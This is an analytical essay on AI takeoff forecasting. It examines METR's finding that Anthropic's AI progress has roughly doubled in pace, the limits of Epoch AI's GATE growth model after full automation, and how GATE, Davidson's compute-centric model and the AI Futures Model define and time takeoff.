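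According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

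METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

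Other ways of analysing the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration would be measurement error.

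METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors had a large influence in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move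 faster. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain. According to Davidson, the removed material includes METR's analysis of several specific bottlenecks, which would help most in judging how far the acceleration can go.

Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 estimates supply GATE's training requirement and who now works at METR, drew a stronger conclusion. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold in its safety policy. That threshold is met when overall progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted report. She also calculated that if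 the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Davidson's reaction was more cautious. AI had added more research labour than he expected from the rise in its test scores, so he now thinks the first step of the loop is much stronger than he had thought. He changed his view of the other two steps only slightly. The evidence counts against the extreme view of compute bottlenecks, because progress sped up while the growth of training compute didn't. It can't test the moderate view, because a limit of several times today's pace wouldn't have had any effect yet. Davidson now thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely, but far from inevitable.

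### A link that GATE leaves out

METR's finding is hard to explain with GATE's research equation. With λ at 0.14, doubling the pace of software progress takes 141 times as much spending. Anthropic's research budget is very unlikely to have grown that much in a year. If the exponent were 0.4 and the input were labour, doubling the pace would take less than six times as much research labour, which new staff and AI agents together could more plausibly supply.

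The true requirement may be higher, because test scores also rise with training compute. If compute and algorithms had each contributed half of earlier progress and compute's contribution stayed the same, software progress would have had to triple for the total to double. That would take about 2,600 times as much money in GATE, or 16 times as much research labour.

Other evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI has made its staff much more productive, though perhaps not 16 times more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, this means AI coding agents have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. But more code doesn't always mean more progress. Another METR study found that software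 maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a well-known automated test. And with an exponent of 0.4, doubling every researcher's productivity would speed up progress by only 32%. Either Anthropic's research labour has far more than doubled, or progress responds to labour more strongly than Stockfish's history suggests, or factors other than AI explain more of the acceleration than METR thinks.

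On balance, the assessment supports the link that GATE lacks, because AI appears to be speeding up AI research directly while it has done little to make the world economy richer. The evidence comes from only one company and mainly covers tasks with clear answers. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers may be a better guide to the world's software, which is what GATE models.

A feedback loop in which AI improvements speed up further research can double the pace of research and still fade, so evidence that the loop exists doesn't show that an explosion will follow. To judge whether the loop will fade, researchers would need to know how much additional progress each improvement brings when compute is held fixed, and no laboratory has published that measurement.

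Epoch could add the missing link without rebuilding the model by letting the planner assign some of the digital workforce to research, with an exponent of 0.4 for their labour and experimental compute as a separate input. The planner would then have a reason to assign digital workers to research before the rest of the economy, and effective compute could grow much faster than the chip stock. How much difference this made after full automation would depend on the software ceiling. At the default of 10,000, research might already have achieved much of the possible gain. At the 10^12 that Epoch AI's documentation allows, most of the gain would remain, and steep adjustment costs for chips would no longer be enough to stop the digital workforce growing a hundredfold in a year.

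## What AI capability means after full automation

Epoch AI defines AI capability in GATE as the fraction of economically useful tasks that AI can automate. People can already do these tasks, and the measure stops at 100%. A system trained with 10^37 eFLOP would therefore have the same capability as one trained with 10^47. Even if better algorithms enlarged the digital workforce a hundredfold in a year, GATE would still treat each digital worker as equivalent to one person. In the technical paper, *GATE*, Epoch notes that the framework would work with any other function linking compute to automation. But any replacement would also produce a share of tasks, with the same ceiling.

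Epoch also measures digital workers against humans, counting them by how many people it would take to do the same amount of a task as the AI. This count is undefined for work that no number of people could do.

This affects individual tasks long before full automation. Stockfish, the chess program from the previous section, plays far better than any human. A thousand club players voting on every move would still lose to it, so its ability can't be expressed as a number of ordinary players.

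### When training stops paying

According to Epoch AI, the planner in GATE stops using compute for training once AI can do every task, because the main value of training in the model is to widen the range of tasks AI can do. Epoch gives this as an example of why GATE is likely to predict poorly after full automation. In reality, there may be valuable tasks that humans can't do, and further training might make AI capable of them.

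The model's equations imply, however, that training should keep some value for a while after full automation, because the hardest tasks still need extra inference. More training reduces this extra inference until total training reaches 10^36.5 eFLOP. The table shows how much computation one unit of effective labour would need if digital workers did all the work in the mix that requires the least computation. The figures come from the equations, not from Epoch's simulation.

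| Training total (eFLOP) | Computation per unit of effective labour (eFLOP a year) |
|---|---|
| 10^34 (full automation) | 4.9 × 10^25 |
| 10^35 | 5.1 × 10^23 |
| 10^36 | 9.9 × 10^21 |
| 10^36.5 | 4.8 × 10^21 |
| 10^40 | 4.8 × 10^21 |

The first tenfold increase in training after full automation makes digital labour almost 100 times cheaper. The real saving would be smaller at first, because people would still do some of the hardest tasks, but the planner would have good reason to continue training. It would probably stop slightly short of 10^36.5 eFLOP, since the last of the training helps with only a tiny share of tasks. If effective compute started at 10^34 eFLOP a year and tripled annually, and half of it went to training, reaching 10^36.5 eFLOP would take six to seven years. Epoch's statement that training ends at full automation therefore seems to be a simplification.

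Beyond that point, better chips and algorithms can still make digital workers cheaper. Further training achieves nothing.

### Cheaper work and new kinds of work

Progress in AI can add digital workers, make each one cheaper to run, or let AI do things that no human can. GATE includes the first two. More chips mean more workers, while training and better algorithms reduce the cost of running each one. GATE has no variable for work beyond human ability.

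This gap arises partly because GATE measures all progress in effective compute. Epoch gives the example of knowledge distillation, in which developers train a small AI system to imitate a larger one. Distillation reproduces existing abilities with much less compute but does less to create new ones. A new design for AI systems might instead make a previously impossible task achievable while saving little compute on other tasks. Epoch considered the relationship between the two kinds of progress too poorly understood to model them separately.

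GATE combines two kinds of AI progress: doing existing work with less compute and gaining new abilities. Before full automation, combining them mainly makes the model's timing less accurate, because both kinds let AI automate more tasks. After full automation, GATE counts only the compute savings. If a breakthrough halved the compute needed for existing work and also opened up an entirely new science, GATE would include only the halving.

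Epoch couldn't fix this just by lengthening the line of tasks. The tasks are complements (ρ is below zero), so effective labour falls to zero if any stretch of the line has no workers. If the line included tasks that nobody can do today, the formula would give a world output of zero in 2025.

Superhuman work would have to enter the model somewhere else. It could raise general productivity, which Epoch holds constant. Or it could count as a better way of doing an old task, which is how Jones and Tonetti treat most innovations. A digital surgeon who saved twice as many patients as the best human surgeon might then count as two surgeons. But Epoch fixes the minimum computation for a digital worker on each task, so extra training can't make one digital worker count as two. The paper mentions "overcapable" systems, meaning large ones that do simple work, but only because running them might waste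 computation.

### A billion researchers or one discovery

If research makes up 1% of all tasks and the human workforce is spread evenly across tasks, 36 million people do research. Adding a billion digital researchers of human ability would take 10^33 eFLOP a year if each used the minimum compute for GATE's hardest task. That is roughly a tenth of the world's effective compute at full automation.

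Under the formula for effective labour, these researchers would raise world output by about 0.9%, or $1 trillion a year in an economy of the starting size. Even an infinite number of researchers would raise it by only 1%, because the other 99% of tasks would limit the total. Their discoveries would not make the economy more productive. GATE's planner would never choose this arrangement, because it could get effective labour equal to 57 times the human workforce by spreading the same compute across all tasks.

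A single system trained with 100 times the 10^36.5 eFLOP requirement might, in a year, find a way to store electricity that no human team could have found. If the discovery made the whole economy 1% more productive, it would be worth slightly more than the billion researchers, and its value would increase as the economy grew.

In GATE, the system would leave the share of tasks that AI can do at 100% and would not change the cost of digital workers or general productivity. If it ran on 10^24 eFLOP a year, it would count as one digital worker on the hardest task. Training it would look like a mistake, because the planner could have used the compute to run more workers. The discovery has no value in the model, although the billion researchers are worth a trillion dollars a year.

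One objection is that enough researchers of human ability might eventually make the same discovery. Whether they would depends partly on speed, which GATE also ignores. The model counts the work done in a year, so a thousand digital workers at human speed are equivalent to one working a thousand times as fast. In research, the two may be very different. With the exponent of 0.4 from the Stockfish study, a thousand researchers working in parallel make progress only about 16 times as fast as one. A single researcher at a thousand times human speed could build each result on the last, and might come much closer to a thousandfold gain if experiments could be run fast enough.

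The rest of the objection depends on how many important problems need an idea that no amount of human-level effort would produce. If few do, counting human equivalents leaves out little besides the effect of speed. If many do, it leaves out what may be the most valuable work AI does.

### Effective compute beyond the human level

A user could try to get round the ceiling by measuring capability by total training compute instead of the share of tasks. When algorithms and total computation reach their limits in GATE, the world would have 2 × 10^42 eFLOP a year, about 600,000 times the 10^36.5 eFLOP required for full automation. One year's compute could therefore train a system 5.8 orders of magnitude above that requirement. This is almost as large as the increase that takes AI from 10% of human tasks to all of them in GATE, which is 5.9 orders of magnitude.

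The conclusion that such a system would be as far above people as people are above the AI of 2025 depends on two assumptions. The first is that each tenfold increase in effective compute continues to bring useful new abilities above the human level, much as it does below. The second is that better algorithms and more chips remain interchangeable at that scale. Research on scaling laws gives some reason to expect larger systems to keep improving, but it measures performance on particular tests, and a better score doesn't show what new work a system could do or what anyone would pay for it.

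GATE's parameters can't define AI capability after full automation, because none of them describes capability above the human level. The training requirement comes from comparisons with the human brain and evolution. For the compute needed to run the hardest task, Epoch started with Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that the brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP a second, then raised it by one to two orders of magnitude because the brain is so efficient.

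An old forecast in the paper's appendix shows how much comparisons between computers and brains depend on having a human example. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain's visual cortex was 1.6 million times as powerful as the computers then used for vision. At the pace of Moore's law, computers would close that gap in about 40 years, by 2016, which Epoch considers remarkably accurate. Moravec could make the estimate because a working visual cortex existed, but nobody can estimate the computation of a mind that does what people can't in the same way, because there is no working example.

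### The charge of ignoring superhuman AI

Greenblatt made this criticism before Epoch released the model. In the review, Greenblatt argued that GATE makes "fatal" assumptions about the most important questions in AI takeoff: how the returns to software research fall as algorithms approach their limits, how AI gets better at research as developers train it with more compute, and whether AI could greatly change how fast the world builds chip factories. Greenblatt called these assumptions "effectively equivalent to ignoring superhuman performance", in either speed or quality. Greenblatt also suggested that very superhuman AI might even bypass the existing chip industry, for example with nanotechnology.

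Greenblatt spent about three hours on the review, skimmed some sections and was often unsure what the model included. The first complaint is the weakest, because GATE does slow software progress near a ceiling. The second is largely correct, since AI in the model contributes to research only by making the world richer. The third is correct, because Epoch's adjustment costs for chips never change, and a planner with superhuman engineers faces the same penalty for rapid expansion as one without them. Removing these costs made growth several times as fast in the earlier worked example, so AI that found a way to produce chips much faster could greatly speed up growth, even if it did nothing else that people can't.

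Greenblatt also found that the interactive model's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than Greenblatt's median expectation, and couldn't find settings that would make up for the difference. In an interview with Greenblatt on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host summarised this kind of future, saying that once AI has taken over AI research, another four or five years of progress at the current pace would produce a system better than people at any job. At the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, for instance, it would learn to do better process engineering. GATE could represent that system only as additional or cheaper engineers.

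Epoch's documentation also thanks the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo for feedback on GATE, but doesn't describe what Kokotajlo said.

Epoch doesn't seem to have answered Greenblatt point by point, but it concedes much of the argument when it warns about tasks beyond human ability. Potlogea and Ho also acknowledge that some AI researchers find the model far too conservative. They respond that sceptics criticise it from the other direction, for leaving out robots, market power and the slow spread of new technology. They treat this criticism from both sides as one reason to take the simulations seriously but have only moderate confidence in explosive growth.

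That is a reasonable defence of moderate confidence, but it doesn't answer Greenblatt. The omissions don't necessarily cancel out. Slow adoption and a shortage of robots would mostly delay growth before full automation, while superhuman abilities could matter most afterwards.

The omission could bias GATE towards higher growth as well as lower. Golub points out that AI research can have harmful side effects, including political instability and loss of control over weapons and biological hazards, and that the companies doing the research don't bear all of the harm. Systems that can do things no human can might increase these dangers along with the benefits. GATE's planner values only consumption, and AI can't destroy any of it in the model.

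### Uneven abilities

In GATE, AI masters tasks in a fixed order, so superhuman work could only come after the last human task. Epoch's more recent tests suggest that AI progress is less orderly. Epoch AI's podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* covers FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark of research problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, so an AI system that solves one has outdone human experts on that problem.

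In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

An AI system could therefore solve an open problem in mathematics while still failing at ordinary office work. GATE would place it below full automation and count the solution as a little more human-level labour. If such discoveries become common before AI can do every job, GATE will leave out their effects on growth both before full automation, the period it was built to describe, and afterwards.

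## Takeoff in the economy and takeoff inside an AI laboratory

AI researchers use the word "takeoff" for a rapid transition from AI with limited effects to AI that transforms the world, but they disagree about where it begins and ends. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured it from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Other forecasters measure it from the point when AI can do a substantial share of people's work. An economist might look only at economic output.

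### Takeoff as faster growth

GATE's results suit an economic definition of takeoff as the time it takes growth in world output to rise from about 3% a year to above 30%, though Epoch doesn't define the term for the model. Full automation is a useful reference point because growth could take off before or after AI can do every task.

Epoch hasn't published this duration for the default run, but it is probably only a few years. Growth reaches 23% in 2027, two years into the simulation, and Potlogea and Ho describe massive accelerations within the first five years. Full automation comes later. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that GATE with its median parameters predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI), or roughly human-level AI, in 2034.

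The default run is fast because the planner invests so much. If training compute instead grew by half an order of magnitude a year, close to its historical trend, economic growth would jump to about 14% as soon as AI began to automate new tasks and pass 30% about six years later, by the simple formula used earlier for partial automation. Full automation would follow five or six years after that.

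These durations depend heavily on the FLOP gap, the range of training compute over which automation spreads. In the technical paper, *GATE*, Epoch suggests changing the gap to compare rapid and gradual automation. If the gap fraction were 80% instead of 55%, the same formula would give a takeoff of about 11 years.

Takeoff in this sense can therefore end well before full automation, or not happen at all. In the earlier worked example with adjustment costs, a fully automated economy using 2025 chips and algorithms grew by only 10% to 13% a year.

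### Davidson's compute-centric model

In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson considered measuring takeoff by the number of years economic growth takes to rise from 5% to 30%. This measure would be easy to observe, but he noted that AI's abilities might grow explosively while bottlenecks delayed or limited the effect on output.

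Davidson measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means organisations would find it profitable to rearrange their work around the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough compute to replace everyone doing the tasks. He counts as cognitive anything that people could do remotely or that the brain does, so a plumber's job includes some cognitive tasks, such as interpreting what a leaking pipe looks like. Unlike GATE's full automation, his endpoint doesn't require AI to fix the pipe.

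The 20% starting point is arbitrary. Davidson thought that 5% could reflect a single success such as self-driving cars, and that by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. He estimated that at 20%, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if companies used it wherever it was profitable.

Davidson estimated how long takeoff would last by dividing the FLOP gap, in orders of magnitude, by the yearly growth of effective compute in the largest training run. His best guess for the gap was four orders of magnitude, though he thought anything from one to eight was plausible. He first assumed that humans did all the research and that investment rose as people recognised AI's potential. Effective compute would then grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, and crossing the gap would take eight years. A more careful simulation with additional bottlenecks gave about 12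 years.

Davidson then let AI take over part of the work, which cut the time to about five years. His formula for the effect of automation on output has the same form as GATE's ceiling on effective labour, with slightly weaker bottlenecks. If AI does half of all tasks, output rises two- to eightfold. Davidson also applied this reasoning to hardware and software research, whereas Epoch applies it only to output. In his model, AI that can do half of research tasks at least doubles research effort, even if the rest of the economy hasn't changed much. Software research in his model also needs physical compute for experiments.

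Davidson ran the simulation many times with different assumptions. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, with a tenth of the runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. The median was shorter than five years partly because AI research might be easier to automate than the average job. After allowing for what the model left out, Davidson's own estimate was three years, with a wider range.

Davidson separately guessed that superintelligence would arrive less than a year after AI that could do all cognitive tasks. His main reason was that such AI would increase the effort going into software research more than tenfold, when algorithmic efficiency was already doubling about once a year. This argument is much rougher than the simulation, because progress rises less than proportionally with effort. He said the period after AGI hadn't been his main focus.

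The three-year estimate is now mainly of historical interest. With Davidson's original settings, the simulation predicted AGI in about 2040. The AI Futures Project reports that compute and algorithms have since advanced faster than he expected. It also reports that the same simulation, with updated data, gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch programmed the simulation and put it online as *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, two years before it released GATE.

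In 2025, Davidson and a colleague published Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which models software progress after AI has fully automated AI research. To treat software more carefully, the paper leaves out partial automation, hardware research and rising investment, all of which the 2023 model included. It estimates that algorithms could still become 10^6 to 10^16 times more efficient after research is automated. GATE's default limit on algorithmic efficiency gains is 10^4, measured from 2025.

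### From AI 2027 to the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, takeoff happens first inside the laboratory of a fictional company called OpenBrain. In 2027, AI becomes a superhuman coder, then a superhuman AI researcher, then a superintelligence, each within months of the last. AI automates most of the economy later, by about 2029, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

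The forecasters estimated how long today's human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without help. They then simulated how much faster AI would make the work. For example, if people alone would need ten years and AI made research 20 times as fast, the step would take six months.

In December 2025 they replaced this with the AI Futures Model, which has three stages. The first leads to an automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The second leads to a superhuman AI researcher, which makes the company's human researchers obsolete. This also requires what the forecasters call research taste, the skill of choosing promising directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The third leads to superintelligence, which they define as an AI that beats the best people at almost every kind of mental work by twice as much as those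 people beat a typical professional.

The model's main measure of progress is how much AI speeds up AI software research. Better research taste makes each experiment more valuable, which leads to better algorithms and so to AI with better taste, but good ideas also get harder to find. If taste improves quickly enough to outweigh this, each doubling of the research speed-up takes less time than the last. Unlike the earlier AI 2027 model, the model also includes growth in a company's compute.

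With the median settings of the AI 2027 model, each doubling took about 70% as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before if only taste improves. If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings would take about ten months at the old ratio and six and a half years at the new one. But the forecasters are very uncertain about the ratio, and in 38% of their simulations the doublings still get faster.

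With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within one year and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland's own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%. Lifland adjusts the three-year figure more, mainly because the model omits the automation of hardware research, chip production and the rest of the economy, which could supply more compute if software progress stalled.

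Later updates changed the expected start of takeoff more clearly than its length. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The original date was extrapolated from time horizons, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objected that one uncertain parameter, for whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

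By mid-2026, the AI Futures Project had acknowledged the same weakness and added two other ways to estimate the date. One extrapolates the leading company's revenue. The other, which the forecasters trust most, extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coders twice as fast, that the speed-up minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. These estimates imply that an automated coder would arrive in about 21 months. The methods gave similar dates, but all depend on the forecasters' own guesses.

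The mid-2026 version also accounts for the time it takes to train a new AI system that benefits from a better algorithm. This makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Most of the new forecasts are in charts without exact figures, so the December 2025 percentages are still the clearest published estimates of how long takeoff might last. They are probably a little too high for the current model.

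The table compares the three ways of measuring takeoff. The economic definition for GATE is an interpretation of Epoch's results.

| | GATE | Davidson's 2023 model | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | World output grows about 3% a year | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI can replace a company's coders |
| End | World output grows more than 30% a year | AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks | Superintelligence |
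| Unit of progress | Growth rate of output | Share of cognitive tasks | Speed-up of AI software research |
| Feedback loop | Output pays for more chips and research | AI does research, and output pays for more chips and research | AI improves the research that improves AI |
| Published duration | None for this definition, but faster growth over roughly a decade | Median of about 3 years | 26% chance of under 1 year, 43% of under 3 years (December 2025) |

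Davidson's model splits AI research into many tasks and automates them gradually. The AI Futures Project describes GATE the same way, but in GATE, AI affects research only through the money available for it.

### A thousandfold gain and 4% growth

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory automates its research in 2029. Over the next year its algorithms become a thousand times more efficient, while world output grows by 4%.

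Growth of 4% is only slightly above the recent average, so it is not a takeoff by the economic definition. A statistician who saw only the output figures might attribute it to strong trade that year.

Under the AI Futures Model, this would count as a takeoff in progress. The laboratory has passed the automated coder milestone and reached the superhuman researcher milestone, neither of which depends on economic output. Forethought estimates that effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a thousandfold gain in one year would equal three years of progress at that rate. The takeoff would finish that year only if the AI became a superintelligence, which a thousandfold gain in efficiency doesn't guarantee.

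Davidson's definition gives a less certain answer, since automating AI research needn't mean that AI can do every other cognitive job. If AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks at the start of the year and the gap to doing all of them were four orders of magnitude, a thousandfold gain would cover three of those orders and a tenfold increase in training spending would cover the fourth. The takeoff could then be complete within about a year, despite the weak economic growth. But if output were still growing at 4% several years later, it would be hard to argue that companies could readily use the AI. They would either have found it unprofitable or have needed much longer than a year to adapt.

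The combination is also hard to reproduce in the two models that simulate output. Suppose training in GATE follows its trend from 2025 to 2029, reaching about 10^27.7 eFLOP, and better algorithms then raise the total a thousandfold. AI's share of all tasks would rise from 10% to about half. With plentiful digital workers and a fixed capital stock, output could rise about 2.6-fold. Output would also surge in Davidson's simulation, because it ignores delays in putting AI to use.

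Some of the difference could come from the laboratory keeping its algorithms secret. If it owned a tenth of the world's compute, a thousandfold gain there would raise the world's effective compute only about a hundredfold. Explaining the rest would require something GATE leaves out, such as slow adoption, a shortage of robots, or algorithms that are much better at research than at other work. Davidson roughly guessed that unlimited AI workers with no additional machines would raise world output about sixfold but speed up hardware research about a hundredfold, which also suggests a difference between laboratories and the wider economy.

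Even the AI Futures Project's method for projecting revenue fits poorly with 4% growth. The leading company's revenue has so far risen tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which takes about a year. Three years of progress in a single year would therefore imply a thousandfold increase in revenue. Starting from the roughly $20 billion that a frontier company earned in 2025, revenue would reach $20 trillion, whereas 4% growth adds less than $5 trillion to an economy of GATE's starting size. The forecasters don't expect the relationship to hold indefinitely, and it would have to fail here for growth to stay at 4%.

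### Growth of 40% with human-level AI

Suppose world output grows by 40% a year, but no AI is better than a human worker at anything. Computation is cheap, and the world has created an enormous number of digital accountants, drivers, scientists and builders, all of ordinary ability.

GATE is well suited to this case. In the earlier example of a fully automated economy with adjustment costs, growth would reach 40%, a takeoff by the economic definition, if effective compute were somewhere between four and ten times cheaper than in 2025.

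By Davidson's definition, takeoff has also finished if AI can do all cognitive tasks, because his endpoint only requires AI to work as well as a human professional. If AI could do only 60% of those tasks when the boom began, takeoff in his sense would have started but not finished. We couldn't distinguish these cases by the growth rate, because GATE can produce explosive growth at either level of automation.

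Takeoff would not yet be complete under the AI Futures Model's definition, because there is no superintelligence, even though AI might have replaced every coder and matched the best human researchers. Some of the model's simulations look like this inside the laboratory. AI automates research, but progress slows because ideas get harder to find, and the company needs much more compute to go further.

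That situation might not last long. An economy growing by 40% a year could build far more chips, and digital researchers could design better ones. The AI Futures Model includes compute growth from other causes but leaves out these effects. One of the forecasters thinks that including faster compute production would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. An economic takeoff could therefore cause a laboratory takeoff, and better algorithms from a laboratory could also cause an economic boom.

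So GATE's growth figures can't confirm or refute a forecast about AI laboratories. If growth stayed at 4% in 2029, that would be strong evidence against GATE's default run but only weak evidence against the AI 2027 scenario's account of how quickly AI can improve. Growth of 40% would support Epoch's view of automation, but it wouldn't show that superintelligence was near.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

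GATE does not estimate the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, because its measure of capability stops when AI can do every human task. The AI Futures Project points out that neither Epoch nor Davidson claims to have a good model of what happens after that point.

GATE's full automation includes physical work, while Davidson's guess of less than a year to superintelligence starts from AI that can do all cognitive work. If GATE gives 2034 for full automation, adding Davidson's guess therefore doesn't show that superintelligence would arrive by 2035. Superintelligence could even come before full automation. In the AI 2027 scenario, it arrives about two years before AI has automated most of the economy.

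To produce its own estimate, GATE would need a scale of ability that extends above the human level and a point on that scale that counts as superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's definition would work, because it measures ability against the differences among people. Epoch would then have to estimate how much more training it takes to reach that point. Davidson's report contains a rough starting point. He extrapolated ("heroically", in his word) from data on brain size and IQ that a brain ten times as large would gain about 120 IQ points, and that the equivalent change in AI would take 10 to 100 times as much training.

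If the best humans are 60 IQ points above the median professional, a superintelligence by the AI Futures Project's definition would be another 120 points above the best humans. It would need 10 to 100 times the effective training compute of an AI that matched them. With effective training compute tripling every year, that increase would take two to four years. At the thousandfold annual gain of the imaginary laboratory, it would take four to eight months. These figures only illustrate the method, because IQ has no clear meaning so far above the human range and nobody has data on how training compute translates into ability there.

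GATE would also have to calculate the rate of progress instead of assuming it. This would require giving AI a direct role in research, and raising the software ceiling if Forethought's estimate of the remaining gains is right. For GATE's planner to keep training AI after full automation, superhuman ability would have to add economic value. The simulation would need time steps shorter than the current one year, because an eight-month takeoff could begin and end between two data points.

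METR's simpler model also leaves this question out. It predicts when AI will automate AI research but not how long superintelligence will take after that, because it doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill that could keep improving beyond the human level.

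## The projections against events and other growth models

Nearly two years of the period that GATE simulates have now passed, and the default run's early figures look badly wrong. According to Potlogea and Ho, the planner's optimal investment in AI in 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24% of GWP, compared with 20% in the launch post, *GATE*. World output then grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely.

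Actual spending was about a hundredth of that. Epoch AI's chip data, described earlier, show the world's stock roughly tripling in 2025 to the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, so buyers added about 10 million. At GATE's starting price of about $31,500 per H100, these would cost $315 billion. Newer chips offer up to 2.3 times as much performance per dollar, and at their price the same computing power would cost about $140 billion. If the stock grows another 2.6-fold in 2026, the same method gives a cost between $330 billion and $760 billion. Buildings, power supplies and research cost extra, but even three times the highest of these figures would be less than a tenth of what the planner spends.

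World growth has hardly changed. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Bank of America's economists put AI's current effect on the economy at 0.1%, compared with global growth of 3.5%. The bank thinks the productivity boom could eventually be ten times larger, or about 1%. GATE's default run would require next year's growth to add about $25 trillion to an economy of the model's starting size.

The planner gets surprisingly few chips for its money. GATE starts with about 10^28 FLOP a year for running AI, equivalent to roughly 320,000 H100s, while the real stock at the start of 2025 was closer to five million. If the planner spent the whole $25 trillion on chips, it would pay about 460 times the normal price because of adjustment costs and end the year with the equivalent of two million H100s.

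| | GATE's default run | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| AI spending in 2025 | $25 trillion | roughly $140–315 billion on chips |
| Chips at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents | 2 million at most | about 15 million |
| Growth of world output | 23% in 2027 | 3.5%, as of May 2026 |

The default run therefore spends far too much and still ends up with far too little computing power.

### How the default run reaches 23%

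Even with so few chips, GATE's economy takes off by 2027 because the planner can put a large share of the world's chips into one training run. A rough calculation with the default settings shows how much this matters.

Suppose the planner devotes half of its compute to training. In 2025 that is 5 × 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the model's starting total. If the planner also spends a tenth of world output on chips, the chip stock grows fivefold and algorithms become about twice as good, so half of the effective compute in 2026 is 5 × 10^28 eFLOP. After two years, effective training compute has grown about 1,100-fold, compared with tenfold at the historical trend.

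That is enough for AI to do about 20% of all tasks, up from 10%. By the formula used earlier for partial automation, output could then rise by up to 22%. The close match with Epoch's 23% is partly luck, because digital workers would still be scarce on the newest tasks and the planner's real choices are more complicated. But the calculation suggests that the 2027 figure comes largely from the sudden jump in training, which is possible only because a single planner controls every chip.

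### Why the planner invests at once

Potlogea and Ho attribute the planner's enormous spending to the value of human work. People worldwide earn roughly $50 trillion a year from work, and AI would capture much of that at full automation. At the planner's discount rate, an extra $50 trillion of output ten years from now is worth about $31 trillion today. If people are twice as rich by then, it is worth about $11 trillion, which is roughly what the planner would pay to bring full automation forward by one year.

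The planner has perfect foresight, so it also gains nothing by waiting to see whether the technology works. Starting early saves money, because chips cost more when the stock grows faster, and an early start spreads the expansion over more years.

Two of Epoch's optional add-ons should make the planner more cautious. The research wedge barely changes investment in 2025. It weakens only the incentive to do research, and much of the planner's spending goes on compute. Adding investor uncertainty, with a 50% chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks, reduces investment substantially from 24% of GWP, but still leaves it at around 15%, or about $16 trillion.

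A 50% chance that full automation is possible is still a 50% chance of an immense payoff, and automating 30% of tasks would be valuable in itself. Given the adjustment costs, if all the money went on chips, a fall in spending from 24% to 15% would mean that the planner valued the last chip it bought only about 30% less. To bring spending down to what buyers actually spent on chips in 2025, that value would have to be 25 to 30 times lower, and ordinary doubts about AI would hardly reduce it that much.

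### Underinvestment or a faulty model

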